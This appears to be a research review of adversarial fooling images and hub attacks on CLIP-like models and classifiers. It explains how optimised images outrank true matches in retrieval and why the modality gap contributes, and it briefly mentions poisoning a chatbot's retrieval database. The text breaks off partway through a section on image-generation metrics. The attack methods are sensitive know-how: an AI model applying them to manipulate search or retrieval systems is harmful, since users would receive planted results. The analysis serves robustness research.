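Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single image that CLIP would score highly for many unrelated texts. With $s(x,c)$ as the CLIP score of image $x$ for caption $c$, they minimised

$$L(x)=-\min_{c\in C}s(x,c),$$

where $C$ is the set of targeted captions. Only the worst-matching caption counts at any moment. Each gradient step raises the score for that caption until another becomes the lowest, so the search cannot succeed by matching a few captions extremely well and neglecting the rest. An average over captions would allow that.

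They minimised this loss in three ways. The simplest started from a random image and followed the gradient for 1,000 steps, with no limit on how much each pixel could change. Another used projected gradient descent (PGD) from an existing picture and let each pixel change by up to 15/255. Limits of 10/255 or less gave poor results.

The remaining method needs only CLIP's scores, not its weights. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES generates about 31 candidates per round and shifts the next round towards those that scored better. The team searched the 7,056 numbers from which the decoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produces a 336 by 336 pixel picture, because searching the pixels directly this way would be hopeless. The search took 18,000 rounds, or more than half a million scored images. Philip Bontrager and colleagues had used a similar method in 2018 to evolve synthetic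 fingerprints that matched many people's real ones.

The first targets were the titles of ten famous paintings, each with the artist's name.

| Image | CLIP score for the ten titles | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Each painting | 0.27 to 0.33 for its own title, 0.03 to 0.20 for the others | The painting |
| Random noise | 0.12 to 0.18 | Static |
| Gradient search from a random image | 0.54 to 0.55 | Close to static |
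| PGD from an existing picture | 0.45 to 0.49 | The picture, with visible artefacts |
| Evolutionary search | 0.32 to 0.38 | Unrecognisable |

CLIP scored every real painting highest for its correct title, so it recognizes these works well by any ordinary test. Yet the gradient-made image scored higher for "Mona Lisa" than the Mona Lisa itself, 0.55 to 0.32, and beat the other nine paintings on their own titles by similar margins. The evolved image also outscored the paintings, but only slightly.

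For a larger test, Freiberger and colleagues aimed an image at 25 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and compared it with the 50 real validation photographs of each class. The gradient-made image outscored 99.92% of the photographs, or all but one of 1,250. The PGD image outscored 99.76% and the evolved one 97.92%. The same images also scored well on the 975 untargeted classes, where the gradient-made one outscored 87.3% of the real photographs on average.

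The team attributed this to related meanings, since ImageNet contains many similar classes. When they targeted half the terms under a heading such as "dog" or "vegetable", the image scored nearly as well on the other half. But related meanings may not fully explain the result. Twenty-five random classes can hardly be closely related to most of the other 975, and the embeddings of unrelated texts also have something in common, as the image search measurements below show.

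Images aimed at more classes scored lower, but even those aimed at all 1,000 scored at least as high as most real photographs. The attack also worked on two later models, BLIP and SigLIP. A version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder resisted the attack somewhat better, and its fooling images scored about the same as real photographs. All of these models were trained contrastively on image-text pairs, so the results show that the problem is not unique to OpenAI's network, but not how models trained in other ways would fare.

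### Keeping the picture presentable

Static in a list of search results would make people suspicious. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FoCLIP*, therefore tried to raise the score while keeping a recognisable picture. They started from an image of sunflowers and minimised

$$L=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(x,c_i)+\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big[s(x,c_i)\big]+\beta\,L_{\text{pixel}}.$$

The first term raises the average score over the $n$ captions. The second penalises differences between the captions' scores, which has roughly the same effect as the minimum in the CLIPMasterPrints loss. The third penalises pixel values outside a chosen range, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

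With the range set to 0 to 1, the average score for the ten painting titles was nearly 0.66, and Chen and colleagues described the picture as about as clear as the original. This is well above PGD's 0.45 to 0.49, but their search had more freedom than PGD did with its budget of 15/255. The pixel term keeps values in a valid range but does not limit how far they move from the sunflowers. Much of the gain apparently comes from colour, because the scores drop sharply when the images are converted to greyscale.

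In 2021 and 2022, before other image generators overtook the method, many artists and programmers made pictures by searching for a high CLIP score. They wanted the pictures to look like the text, and they ran into the same problem. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) searched the codes from which a generator called VQGAN produces images, and averaged the gradient over random crops and other alterations of each picture. A similar project, CLIPDraw, drew with curves instead of pixels. *CLIPAG* (2023) quotes CLIPDraw's warning that optimised images often "fool the system through adversarial means", and explains that such projects avoided searching pixels directly for this reason.

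The crops are not just a technical convenience. *FuseDream* (2021) replaces the CLIP score with its average over altered copies,

$$s_{\text{aug}}(x,t)=\mathbb E_{x'\sim\pi(x)}\big[s(x',t)\big],$$

where $\pi(x)$ produces random versions of $x$ with shifted colours, positions and sizes, or with a piece cut out. A pattern must now raise the score on most of the copies at once. Fooling images tend to fail this test. When Freiberger's team blurred one square of a CLIPMasterPrint, the score fell by 0.1 to 0.2 wherever the square was, a larger loss than real paintings usually suffered.

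Averaging over altered copies of the image seems to have done more than the generator to make the results recognisable. An experiment in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) searched over raw pixels without a generator, using 32 altered views per step. Ordinary CLIP still yielded interpretable pictures, though with more fine-grained noise than versions trained to resist attack. The evolved CLIPMasterPrint, made with a generator's decoder and no altered copies, was unrecognisable. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in other ways, but together they show that CLIP gives high scores to nonsense as well as to pictures people would accept. Which kind a search finds depends on what it has to satisfy besides the score.

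### Why one image can outrank every true match

Classification compares texts for a given image, so if the image's probability for "dog" rises, its probability for "cat" has to fall. Image search instead ranks images for each text, so one image can rank first for every text if it scores higher for each than that text's true match.

CLIP's true matches score only about 0.3, which is easy to beat. Suppose that the ten painting titles had embeddings at right angles to each other, so that they had nothing in common. A vector pointing towards their average would still have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.32$ with each. In general, for $n$ text embeddings of length 1 whose average similarity to one another is $\rho$, the highest average similarity that any vector can have with them is

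$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}},$$

and the vector that achieves it points towards their mean. As $n$ grows, this approaches $\sqrt\rho$. If the texts had nothing in common, it would shrink to zero and one image could not match thousands of queries.

In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) measured similarities in ImageBind, a model that extends CLIP's approach to sound and other kinds of input. Two random texts had an average similarity of 0.219, for which the formula gives a limit of 0.47. Queries had a similarity of 0.454 to their mean, while images averaged only 0.311 with their own captions. An image whose embedding lies close to the mean is therefore more similar to the average query than a correct answer is. CLIP's training does little to prevent this because it rewards matching pairs for scoring higher than mismatched pairs in the same batch,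 not for having a high score. Freiberger and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to the modality gap, the separation between the regions that image and text embeddings occupy.

To exploit this, Zhang and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 100 random captions and used PGD to alter an arbitrary image so that its embedding was close to that average. They added the altered image, which they call an adversarial hub, to a collection of 5,000 photographs and searched the collection with 25,000 captions. The hub came first for more than 21,000 of them, while no ordinary photograph came first for more than 102. The share of captions for which a correct photograph came first fell from 48.4% to 10.9%.

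The hub image used a perturbation budget of 16/255, close to the one Freiberger's team needed for PGD. Even at 8/255, the hub ranked first for 62.8% of queries, so a single image can match many texts without visibly turning into something else. An attacker can also aim a hub at one subject, such as outdoor adventure, without affecting most other searches.

The attacker needs some knowledge of the model. Hubs made on substitute networks were the top result for about 76% of queries when a substitute closely resembled the target, and for almost none otherwise. The team also attacked an image search application from Pinecone, which sells embedding databases, without access to the exact model. Their hub was the top result for 7.5% of queries and among the first five for 31.7%.

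That application compares images with images, which is harder to attack. When Zhang and colleagues tested this with 200 bird photographs, hubs ranked first for 4% to 20% of queries, compared with 62% to 98% when text queries searched for images. The encoders were the same, so contrastive training alone does not explain the higher rates with text queries. Zhang and colleagues suspect that true matches between images are closer and therefore harder for a hub to outrank. The bird collection was also far smaller and more uniform, which may account for some of the difference.

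Systems that search for texts matching an image have the same weakness. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports an attack that adds a few optimised tokens, or word fragments, to a malicious text. Two tokens put the text among the first five results for 40% of the targeted image queries, and five tokens put it first for all of them. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a single perturbation that works on many images and also works against models other than the one used to make it.

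Chatbots that look up pictures and documents before answering have the same problem. *HV-Attack* (2025) cites an attack in which planting one irrelevant item in the database misled the system on every query. Its own attack slightly alters the image in the user's question, without changing the database.

### Ranking images by a classifier's outputs

One image might also top every list if a supervised classifier did the ranking. Such a classifier gives each image a raw output, or logit, for every class, $z_k(x)=w_k\cdot h(x)+b_k$, so someone could sort photographs for "dog" by their dog logits. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between the logits of one image, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training therefore never directly compares the dog logits of two photographs. CLIP's loss does compare different images' scores for the same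 text, in the term that matches each text against the images of the batch, though only with ordinary images. In this respect the classifier's logits are a worse basis for ranking than CLIP's scores. They also have no upper limit, because the classifier doesn't scale $h(x)$ to length 1.

A supervised classifier has one restriction that CLIP lacks. For a training image with label $y$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_k$ is $(p_k-\mathbf 1[k=y])\,h(x)$, where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $\mathbf 1[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. These gradients sum to zero over all classes, so they never change the sum of the weight vectors. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training, then brings that sum close to zero. As a result, the mean of an image's logits over all classes is nearly the same for every image, and no image can score highly for all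 1,000 ImageNet classes at once. An image could still score highly for 25 of them, since if the mean is zero, logits of 40 for 25 classes require the other 975 to average only about −1.

The output layer of a supervised classifier therefore allows a master image for 25 classes, or even several hundred, but not for all of them. Experiments would have to show whether any actual image produces the necessary features.

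Ranking by probability instead of logits would block the attack. An image's probabilities add up to 1, so if it targets 25 classes, at least one of them gets 4% or less, and any photograph that the classifier confidently assigns to that class will rank above it. CLIP gains the same protection when a user converts its scores into probabilities over a fixed list of texts, but a search engine that accepts any query has no such list. The protection comes from dividing a fixed total probability among the classes for each image, whether the model learned from labels or captions.

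## Whether contrastive training adds a weakness of its own

Two groups of researchers attribute a weakness to contrastive training itself. Gupta and colleagues argue that the loss spreads image embeddings so evenly that classes end up close together, which would affect image-only networks such as SimCLR. Freiberger and colleagues blame the modality gap, which exists only in models that embed two kinds of input, as CLIP does. These explanations need separate tests because SimCLR has no modality gap and CLIP-like models do not spread their embeddings evenly. In ImageBind, for example, even randomly chosen texts have noticeably similar embeddings.

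### The argument from false negatives

SimCLR treats every other image in a batch as a non-match. If two of them show different dogs, the loss pushes their embeddings apart just as it does with a dog and a lorry. Such a pair is called a false negative, and Gupta and colleagues build their argument on it in three steps:

1. Because of false negatives, training spreads individual images evenly over the sphere of possible embeddings.
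2. Even spreading separates the classes poorly, so that images of different classes are not much further apart than images of the same class.
3. When classes are poorly separated, many images lie close to a class boundary, and a small change to the pixels is enough to cross it.

The first step relies on a 2020 proof by Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola. As the number of non-matching images grows, the contrastive loss approaches, up to a constant,

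$$-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb E\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb E_{x^-}\,e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}\Big],$$

where $f(x)$ is an embedding of length 1, $x^+$ is another altered copy of the same image and $x^-$ is a different image. The first term is smallest when the copies coincide, and the second when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly. With labels, the loss can let the images of a class gather at one point, and only the classes have to spread out. The proof describes the ideal minimum, which a real network may not reach.

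The derivation of the second step is weaker. Gupta and colleagues assume that the distance from a class's centre to its boundary is proportional to the area the class occupies on the sphere, but in 128 dimensions a region with a tenth of the area is less than 10% narrower. Their measurements are more convincing. A contrastive network trained with labels placed CIFAR-10 images of different classes on average 1.98 times as far apart as images of the same class. Without labels, the ratio was only 1.19.

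The third step leaves out how sensitive the encoder is to changes in the image. Let $m$ be the distance from an image's embedding to the nearest class boundary, and suppose that a change within the budget $\varepsilon$ moves the embedding by at most $K\varepsilon$. No attack can succeed if $K\varepsilon<m$. Even spreading reduces $m$, but $K$ need not be the same in both networks. A network with half the $m$ is just as robust if its embeddings also move half as far.

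Çağatan and colleagues tested for the link between separation and robustness in eight ResNet-50 networks, seven self-supervised and one trained on labels. They found no meaningful correlation between the networks' robustness and the distances within and between CIFAR-10 classes. The test could have missed a weak link because it covered only eight networks, which differ in many ways besides separation.

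A better predictor of lost accuracy compares how far an attack turns the vector of class logits with how far it turns the encoder's features. Together with a similar ratio for the size of the shift, it accounted for 56% to 85% of the variation in lost accuracy among networks with a frozen encoder and a newly trained output layer. With only eight networks, two random predictors would account for 29% on average, so the finding is tentative. If it holds, part of the vulnerability comes from how the output layer maps the features to logits, which the argument from even spreading does not cover.

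### Matched networks with and without labels

Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks in three ways, each for 1,000 epochs and with nearly the same augmentation, and averaged the results over five runs. They attacked the networks using AutoAttack with $\varepsilon=1/255$.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, cross-entropy | 95.4% | 18.6% | 74.9% | 13.6% |
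| Labels, contrastive loss | 95.5% | 24.3% | 76.3% | 11.9% |
| No labels, contrastive loss | 92.7% | 13.7% | 68.9% | 8.7% |

The contrastive loss does not seem to cause the weakness. When trained with labels, the contrastive network was the most robust on CIFAR-10 and slightly less robust than the cross-entropy network on CIFAR-100. The contrastive network trained without labels was the least robust on both datasets under every attack in the comparison. Its lower clean accuracy explains only a little of this, since on CIFAR-10 it kept 15% of its clean accuracy under attack, while the contrastive network with labels kept 25%.

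To test whether false negatives were responsible, the team stopped SimCLR's loss from pushing apart images with very similar embeddings, which they assumed probably belonged to the same class. The similarity threshold started at 0.99 and fell to 0.7 as the embeddings became more reliable. Accuracy under the same attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 13.7% to 19.3%. After allowing for differences in clean accuracy, the team calculated that the change closed 58% of the gap to supervised contrastive training. Across four attack settings, the share ranged from 58% to 72%.

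This is the best evidence that false negatives cause some of the weakness, because it comes from changing them within one training method. Yet two earlier methods of removing them raised clean accuracy further, to about 95%, but left accuracy under attack at only about 15%. Evidently, handling false negatives well enough to improve clean accuracy does not guarantee robustness.

Some of the remaining gap may arise because labels let the supervised contrastive loss pull images of the same class together, whereas removing false negatives only stops the loss from pushing them apart. The supervised loss also has same-class images in its denominator, which pushes them apart, but the pull from having them in the numerator outweighs this.

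The argument also implies that the weakness should shrink as the number of classes grows. With equal classes, about one non-match in ten is a false negative when there are ten classes, and one in a hundred when there are a hundred. Under AutoAttack, the gap between the two contrastive networks was smaller on CIFAR-100. But under a version of PGD that limits the overall length of the change to 0.25, the network with labels got about twice as many images right on both datasets (18.4% against 8.3% on CIFAR-10, and 9.2% against 4.4% on CIFAR-100). Even a few false negatives could have a large effect, because the loss pushes hardest against the most similar images, but a tenfold reduction in their number should still have made a clearer difference.

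Gupta and colleagues tested networks on UCF101, a collection of video clips of human actions. A network trained on labels and a contrastive one, CVRL, had almost equal accuracy on clean clips, at 59.4% and 60.2%. AutoAttack at 1/255 reduced their accuracy to 12.6% and 3.7%. Another contrastive network, TCLR, fell from 75.5% to 4.0%. The result supports the claim that contrastive networks are more fragile, but it does not show why, because they did not remove false negatives in this test.

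### Self-supervision without negatives

BYOL and DINO are self-supervised but don't train by pushing the representations of different images apart. If self-supervision itself caused the weakness, they should have it too. Gupta and colleagues tested both on ImageNet, using public checkpoints.

| Architecture | Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 0.25/255 | PGD, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 76.7% | 16.2% | 0.7% |
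| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | 69.0% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 75.3% | 10.8% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | 74.6% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Vision transformer | Labels | 81.1% | 47.0% | 27.5% |
| Vision transformer | MoCoV3 | 76.7% | 27.9% | 2.4% |
| Vision transformer | DINO | 78.0% | 51.5% | 14.1% |

Under AutoAttack, BYOL and DINO did slightly better than the networks trained on labels, while SimCLR and MoCoV3, which use negative examples, did much worse. The results from Gupta and colleagues are therefore evidence against contrastive training without labels, not against self-supervised learning as a whole.

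SwAV uses no negative pairs, but it sorts images into clusters that it forces to be equal in size, which also spreads the images evenly. Its accuracy under attack was between SimCLR's and BYOL's, as one would expect if even spreading does harm whether or not negative pairs produce it. The same pattern appeared with ordinary image faults such as blur, noise and fog. SimCLR lost 33% more accuracy than the network trained on labels, SwAV lost 12% more, and BYOL lost about the same amount.

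The AutoAttack column uses a budget of 0.25/255, which is too small a change for an ordinary image file to record. At 1/255, PGD left every ResNet-50 in the table with less than 2% accuracy, whether or not it was trained on labels. Among these networks, the choice of training mattered only for changes too small to save in such a file.

The transformers still differed at the larger budget of 1/255, but their order changed. The one trained on labels kept 27.5%, while DINO, which had led at the smaller budget, kept only 14.1%. MoCoV3 fell almost to zero.

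### Why a larger comparison reached the opposite conclusion

Çağatan and colleagues attacked their eight networks on ImageNet in 34 ways and averaged the results. Eighteen of the attacks compute a separate change for each image. The other sixteen are universal perturbations, which add the same pattern to every image. MoCoV3 kept the highest average accuracy, 40.5%, followed by BYOL with 38.9%. The network trained on labels kept 34.5% and SimCLR 32.1%. Çağatan and colleagues concluded that self-supervised training generally makes networks more robust, and that using negatives does not determine how robust they are, since MoCoV3 uses them.

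The two teams got nearly the same results when they ran the same attack on the same networks. After a single gradient step of 0.25/255, the network trained on labels kept 38.2% in one study and 38.8% in the other. In both studies, SimCLR kept 24.3% and BYOL kept 39.4%. Most of the conflict therefore comes from which other results each team included and how it summarised them.

An average over 34 attacks mixes very weak attacks with ones that defeat every network. An attack that alters one pixel only reduced the accuracy of the network trained on labels from 76.1% to 73.3%, while the EADEN attack, which minimises the size of the change instead of capping it, reduced every network's accuracy to zero. Neither result helps to compare the networks. The average also doesn't represent a real attacker, who would choose the attack that works best, as AutoAttack does for each image.

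The two kinds of attack also ranked the networks differently. With changes computed for each image, the network trained on labels lost 59% of its accuracy on average. DINO, SwAV and SimCLR lost more, between 61% and 64%, and the other four self-supervised networks lost about 55%. With universal perturbations, the network trained on labels and SwAV each lost 50%, and the rest lost between 36% and 44%. The claim that self-supervised networks are more robust holds much better for universal perturbations than for the attacks Gupta and colleagues used.

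SimCLR's ranking also depends on the measure. It kept fewer correct answers than the network trained on labels, 32.1% against 34.5%, but started from a clean accuracy of only 68.9%. It lost a slightly smaller share of its clean accuracy, 53% against 55%. Someone who needs correct answers would still choose the network trained on labels.

Attacks with the same name and budget can differ in strength. PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 0.25/255 reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 10.9% in the test by Gupta and colleagues, but only to 26.8% in the later one. In that later test, the single-step attack did more damage, reducing accuracy to 24.3%. Many steps should do at least as well as one, so the later team's PGD was probably badly tuned for so small a budget. The network trained on labels also had a larger lead over SimCLR under the stronger PGD, at 17 percentage points compared with 9 under the weaker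 one.

The choice of checkpoints matters at least as much. Gupta and colleagues tested MoCoV3 and DINO only as transformers, while Çağatan and colleagues tested them mainly as ResNets. Their combined results for a single gradient step of 0.25/255 show how much the choice of checkpoint affects the outcome.

| Training | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 38.8% | 61.4% |
| MoCoV3 | 42.7% | 46.7% |
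| DINO | 24.7% | 58.4% |

MoCoV3 beats the label-trained network in the first column but trails it by almost 15 points in the second. DINO trains without negatives, so it should be safe if negatives are the problem, but it is by far the weakest ResNet.

Successive versions of MoCo vary just as widely, although all are contrastive. The ResNet versions kept 15.9%, 22.0% and 42.7% under this attack. Longer training cannot explain much of the improvement, because the third version already kept 38.9% after 100 of its 1,000 epochs. Çağatan and colleagues credit larger batches, small extra networks that process the embeddings before they enter the loss, and the momentum encoder, a slowly updated copy of the network that supplies the embeddings for comparison. The momentum encoder seems unlikely to be enough, since the first version already had one and was the least robust. These public checkpoints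 differ in several ways at once, so none of the explanations is well established, but a contrastive loss does not determine how robust a network will be.

The robustness ranking can reverse depending on how a developer adapts the networks. Çağatan and colleagues tested eight networks on CIFAR-10 with a single-step attack. When they trained only a new output layer, the supervised ImageNet network was the most robust, with 42.8% accuracy under attack, and SwAV was the least robust, with 19.4%. When they fine-tuned all the weights, SwAV was the most robust, at 79.9%, and the supervised network was the least, at 62.3%.

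In other tasks, how the networks were originally trained made little difference to how much they lost under attack. The team added a segmentation module, which assigns a class to each pixel, to each of the eight frozen networks. On photographs from the Pascal VOC collection, attacks cut their scores by 73% to 78%. In a test of detecting people, the losses ranged from 75% to 85%, and the network trained on labels was in the middle at 79%.

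Other work leaves the question open. *Adversarial Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Features* (Mehlman and Narayanan, 2025) found, in contrast to Gupta and colleagues, that features from contrastive self-supervision were more resistant than those learned from labels. *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a small test comparing CLIP with XCiT-L12, a robust image classifier. After 80 steps of an attack towards a wrong class, CLIP gave that class a probability of 33% and XCiT-L12 gave it 52%. Both models' predictions had changed by then. The test is weak evidence about which model is safer, because XCiT-L12 started with 14 times as high a probability for the wrong class and the test did not measure robust accuracy.

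Contrastive training without labels made networks more fragile in the matched CIFAR tests, and false negatives explain part of this effect on CIFAR-10. In the public ImageNet models, architecture, extra layers or fine-tuning can outweigh the effect.

### Why matching images and texts stay apart

The modality gap argument starts with the fact that CLIP scores correct matches at only about 0.3. The contrastive loss would be lowest if a photograph and its caption had the same embedding, but it is almost as low once the correct caption scores slightly higher than the other texts.

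*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) explains how training preserves the gap. Before training, the two encoders have random weights and place images in one tight cluster and texts in another, some distance away. The gradient pulls each text towards its own image and pushes it away from all images, with the push proportional to the softmax probabilities in the loss. Texts on the side facing the images receive more than their share of probability, so they are pushed harder and move back. Texts on the far side move forward. The cluster becomes flat, with every text at the same position along the gap.

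Late in training, the probabilities that each text receives from all the images add up to about 1. The opposing forces along the gap then cancel, so training continues to align images and texts in all other directions but no longer closes the gap. Chowers and colleagues proved this for sums of exactly 1, and their simulations, which adjusted the embeddings directly, ended with almost zero loss and a clear gap.

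The explanation is not settled. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including too little training, temperature, and captions that contain less information than images. Chowers and colleagues dispute the last of these with a small calculation. It shows that if two images share one caption, the loss is lowest when all three embeddings coincide, so missing information does not by itself create a gap. The gap closed in some of their simulations that used a different starting arrangement, so a contrastive loss can preserve a gap but does not always do so.

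Whatever its origin, the gap limits the scores of ordinary images. Let $\Delta$ be the length of the vector between the centre of the images and the centre of the texts. In real models, this vector is almost at right angles to the differences among images and among texts. If the angle is exactly right, every ordinary image $x$ and text $t$ satisfy

$$s(x,t)\le 1-\frac{\Delta^2}{2}.$$

A gap of length 1 would thus cap every score at 0.5, and a pair that also differs in other directions would score lower.

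This limit need not apply to an optimised image, because its embedding can lie outside the region that ordinary images occupy. Moving the embedding across the gap raises the image's score for every text by about the same amount. This gives no advantage in classification, but in image search it raises the optimised image's score relative to every other image on every query.

Freiberger and colleagues propose essentially this hypothesis, and one of their results fits it well. Their PGD image still looked like the original, but the embeddings of the two images had a cosine similarity of only 0.29.

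### Moving the two centres together

If the gap makes such images possible, narrowing it should make them less effective. Freiberger and colleagues tested this without retraining CLIP. They computed the average embedding of ImageNet's training images, $c_I$, and of its class labels, $c_T$, and moved every image embedding $u$ and text embedding $v$ towards the other group:

$$u'=u-\lambda(c_I-c_T),\qquad v'=v+\lambda(c_I-c_T).$$

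They set $\lambda=0.25$ to keep as much of the model's accuracy as possible. Before any rescaling, the distance between the centres is multiplied by $1-2\lambda$, so this setting halves it. Reducing the distance to zero would take $\lambda=0.5$.

The team then repeated its test on 25 ImageNet classes. The figures are the share of real photographs that each fooling image outscored.

| Search method | Made for and scored by the original model | Made for the original, scored by the shifted model | Made for and scored by the shifted model |
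|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search from a random image | 99.9% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| PGD from an existing picture | 99.8% | 1.9% | 44.6% |
| Evolutionary search | 97.9% | 1.3% | 38.6% |

Geometry alone could explain why the old fooling images stop working after the shift, so their collapse doesn't show that the shift is a strong defence. Suppose an old fooling image had an embedding exactly at the centre of the texts. The shift moves the texts a quarter of the gap one way and this image a quarter of the gap the other way, leaving them half a gap apart. The average real image is now just as far from the texts, so the fooling image loses the advantage it was made to exploit. An attacker who knows about the shift would search for new images that fool the shifted model.

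The last column shows that success then fell by 37 to 59 percentage points, which is good evidence that the gap contributes to this kind of attack. The hub attacks on ImageBind also support this, since they succeeded far less often when the search compared images with images, where there is no such gap. But halving the gap did not remove the weakness, as a single nonsense image still outscored 63% of the real photographs across 25 classes. The new images also outscored 49% to 77% of the photographs on the original model, which suggests that they exploit errors common to both versions.

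The experiment left half of the gap in place, so it is unknown how much of the weakness would remain without any gap. It also covered only one CLIP model, and it changed the scores of real photographs as well as those of the fooling images. The gap is best regarded as one cause of CLIP's universal fooling images, and it may not be the main cause of the errors that remain.

Chowers and colleagues found a way to narrow the gap further without lowering clean accuracy. They first remove the part of the gap vector that overlaps with differences among the texts, then move the text embeddings along what remains. After this change, models changed their answers less often when the team added random noise to the text embeddings or stored them with less precision. The models were also more robust to reworded answers to questions about images. The first result occurs because noise in two text embeddings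 tilts the boundary between them, and this tilt shifts the boundary less at images close to the texts than at distant ones.

None of these tests used optimised images, and for classification the method cannot protect against them. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that the consequences of the modality gap, and the remedies for it, differ between tasks. Here the difference follows from a theorem proved by Chowers and colleagues. If all text embeddings move by the same vector, at right angles to the differences among them, the squared distance from any given image embedding to every text changes by the same amount. The nearest text therefore stays the nearest, so accuracy on clean images does not fall. This is also true for attacked images. If an attacker has altered a photograph of a dog so that CLIP classifies it as a frog, CLIP will still classify it as a frog after the gap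 has been closed.

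## The same failure in models trained on labels, preferences and self-play

Image classifiers, reward models and Go evaluators were not trained contrastively to match images to captions, and they have no gap between image and text embeddings. If contrastive training or the modality gap fully explained the failure, these models should withstand a search for high scores.

One failure in a network with no self-supervised training is enough to show that the failure does not require such training. It does not show that self-supervision is harmless, which would require comparing matched networks like those Gupta and colleagues trained. A case's value as evidence therefore depends on all of the scorer's training, and for many modern scorers the first and longest stage was self-supervised.

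### Fooling images for ImageNet classifiers

Fooling images predate CLIP by more than six years. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) looked for images that AlexNet would confidently assign to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their evolutionary algorithm kept the best image for each class, and in each round it picked one of these images and altered it at random. If AlexNet gave the new image a higher probability for any class than that class's current best, the new image replaced it. The search used only AlexNet's outputs, not its gradients.

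The results depended on how the algorithm represented an image. When it altered pixels individually, the images looked like static. After 20,000 generations, the median probability across classes was only about 22%, although 45 classes had reached 99% or more. The team then evolved small networks that compute each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which tends to produce symmetrical and repetitive patterns. After 5,000 generations, the median was 88%, about what AlexNet gives natural photographs. Gradient ascent from the average ImageNet image produced a third kind of image, mostly unrecognisable, with a probability of 99.99%.

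The coordinate networks could produce recognisable pictures when people did the scoring. Visitors to a website called PicBreeder had used the same kind of network to breed pictures by picking the ones they liked, and people could recognise many of the results. With AlexNet as the scorer, the method mostly produced patterns with a few characteristic details, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". Removing some of the repeated elements often lowered the score slightly, which suggests that AlexNet responded more to the number of such details than to their arrangement.

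Two things that limit attacks on CLIP gave little protection here. The first is that class probabilities add up to 1, which prevents one image from scoring high for many classes but doesn't stop an attacker from making a separate image for each class. The second is averaging over altered copies of an image. Nguyen and colleagues averaged AlexNet's output over ten crops and mirror images of each picture. Averaging had helped make CLIP-guided pictures recognisable, but with more copies and stronger alterations.

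The images were only partly specific to the network they were made for. About 64% of them got the same label from a second network that differed only in its random starting weights, but only 6% got at least 99% confidence from both. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, agreement on labels fell to about a fifth. Requiring an image to fool several networks at once made the search harder, but when the team averaged the probabilities of three networks, evolution still produced images that reached 90% probability for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

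Nguyen and colleagues then retrained AlexNet with 9,000 fooling images in an extra class. New searches against the retrained network reached a median probability of 11.7%, down from 88.1%. But the network had apparently learned to detect the style of the coordinate networks, because it also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder images in the fooling class, although it had never seen any like them. Retraining did not help LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits. After 15 rounds, evolution still found unrecognisable images with a median probability of 99.99%.

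AlexNet and LeNet learned from labels alone and still have fooling inputs, so such inputs can arise without unlabelled data, captions, a contrastive loss or a cosine read-out. These results don't establish whether CLIP is easier to fool, because AlexNet is a much weaker network (this version misclassified 42.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs) and its probabilities are not comparable with cosine similarities.

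### Scores computed from a classifier

Developers of image generators later used a label-trained classifier to grade whole sets of images. The Inception Score relies on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, and equals

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the network's distribution over classes for image $x$, $p(y)$ is the average of these distributions over the set, and KL measures how much the first differs from the second. The score is high if the network assigns each image confidently to one class and the set covers many classes evenly. With 1,000 classes, it ranges from 1 to 1,000.

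Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, reached an Inception Score of 986 with noise images. For each class in turn, their program started from random pixels and took 100 small steps to raise the classifier's probability for that class. Real ImageNet photographs scored about 64, and published generators at the time scored around 10. When the program started from an image generator's output instead, the result scored 900 but looked no more natural than the original output.

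The formula causes part of the problem. Barratt and Sharma give an example with a perfect classifier and data that are single numbers, drawn from two overlapping bell curves centred on −1 and 1. The generator with the highest score outputs enormous negative and positive numbers instead of imitating the data, because the classifier can assign such numbers to a side with certainty. A score that rewards inputs for being easy to classify can therefore favour unrealistic ones even if the classifier is perfect.

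They also warn that the score can be exploited without a gradient search. Researchers who use it to choose a network design or decide when to stop training are also selecting for high scores, only more slowly.

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares generated images with real ones, so it does not reward a set merely for being easy to classify. It takes Inception's embedding of every image and summarises each set by a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. With $R$ for the real set and $G$ for the generated one,

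$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_R-\mu_G\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_R+\Sigma_G-2(\Sigma_R\Sigma_G)^{1/2}\big).$$

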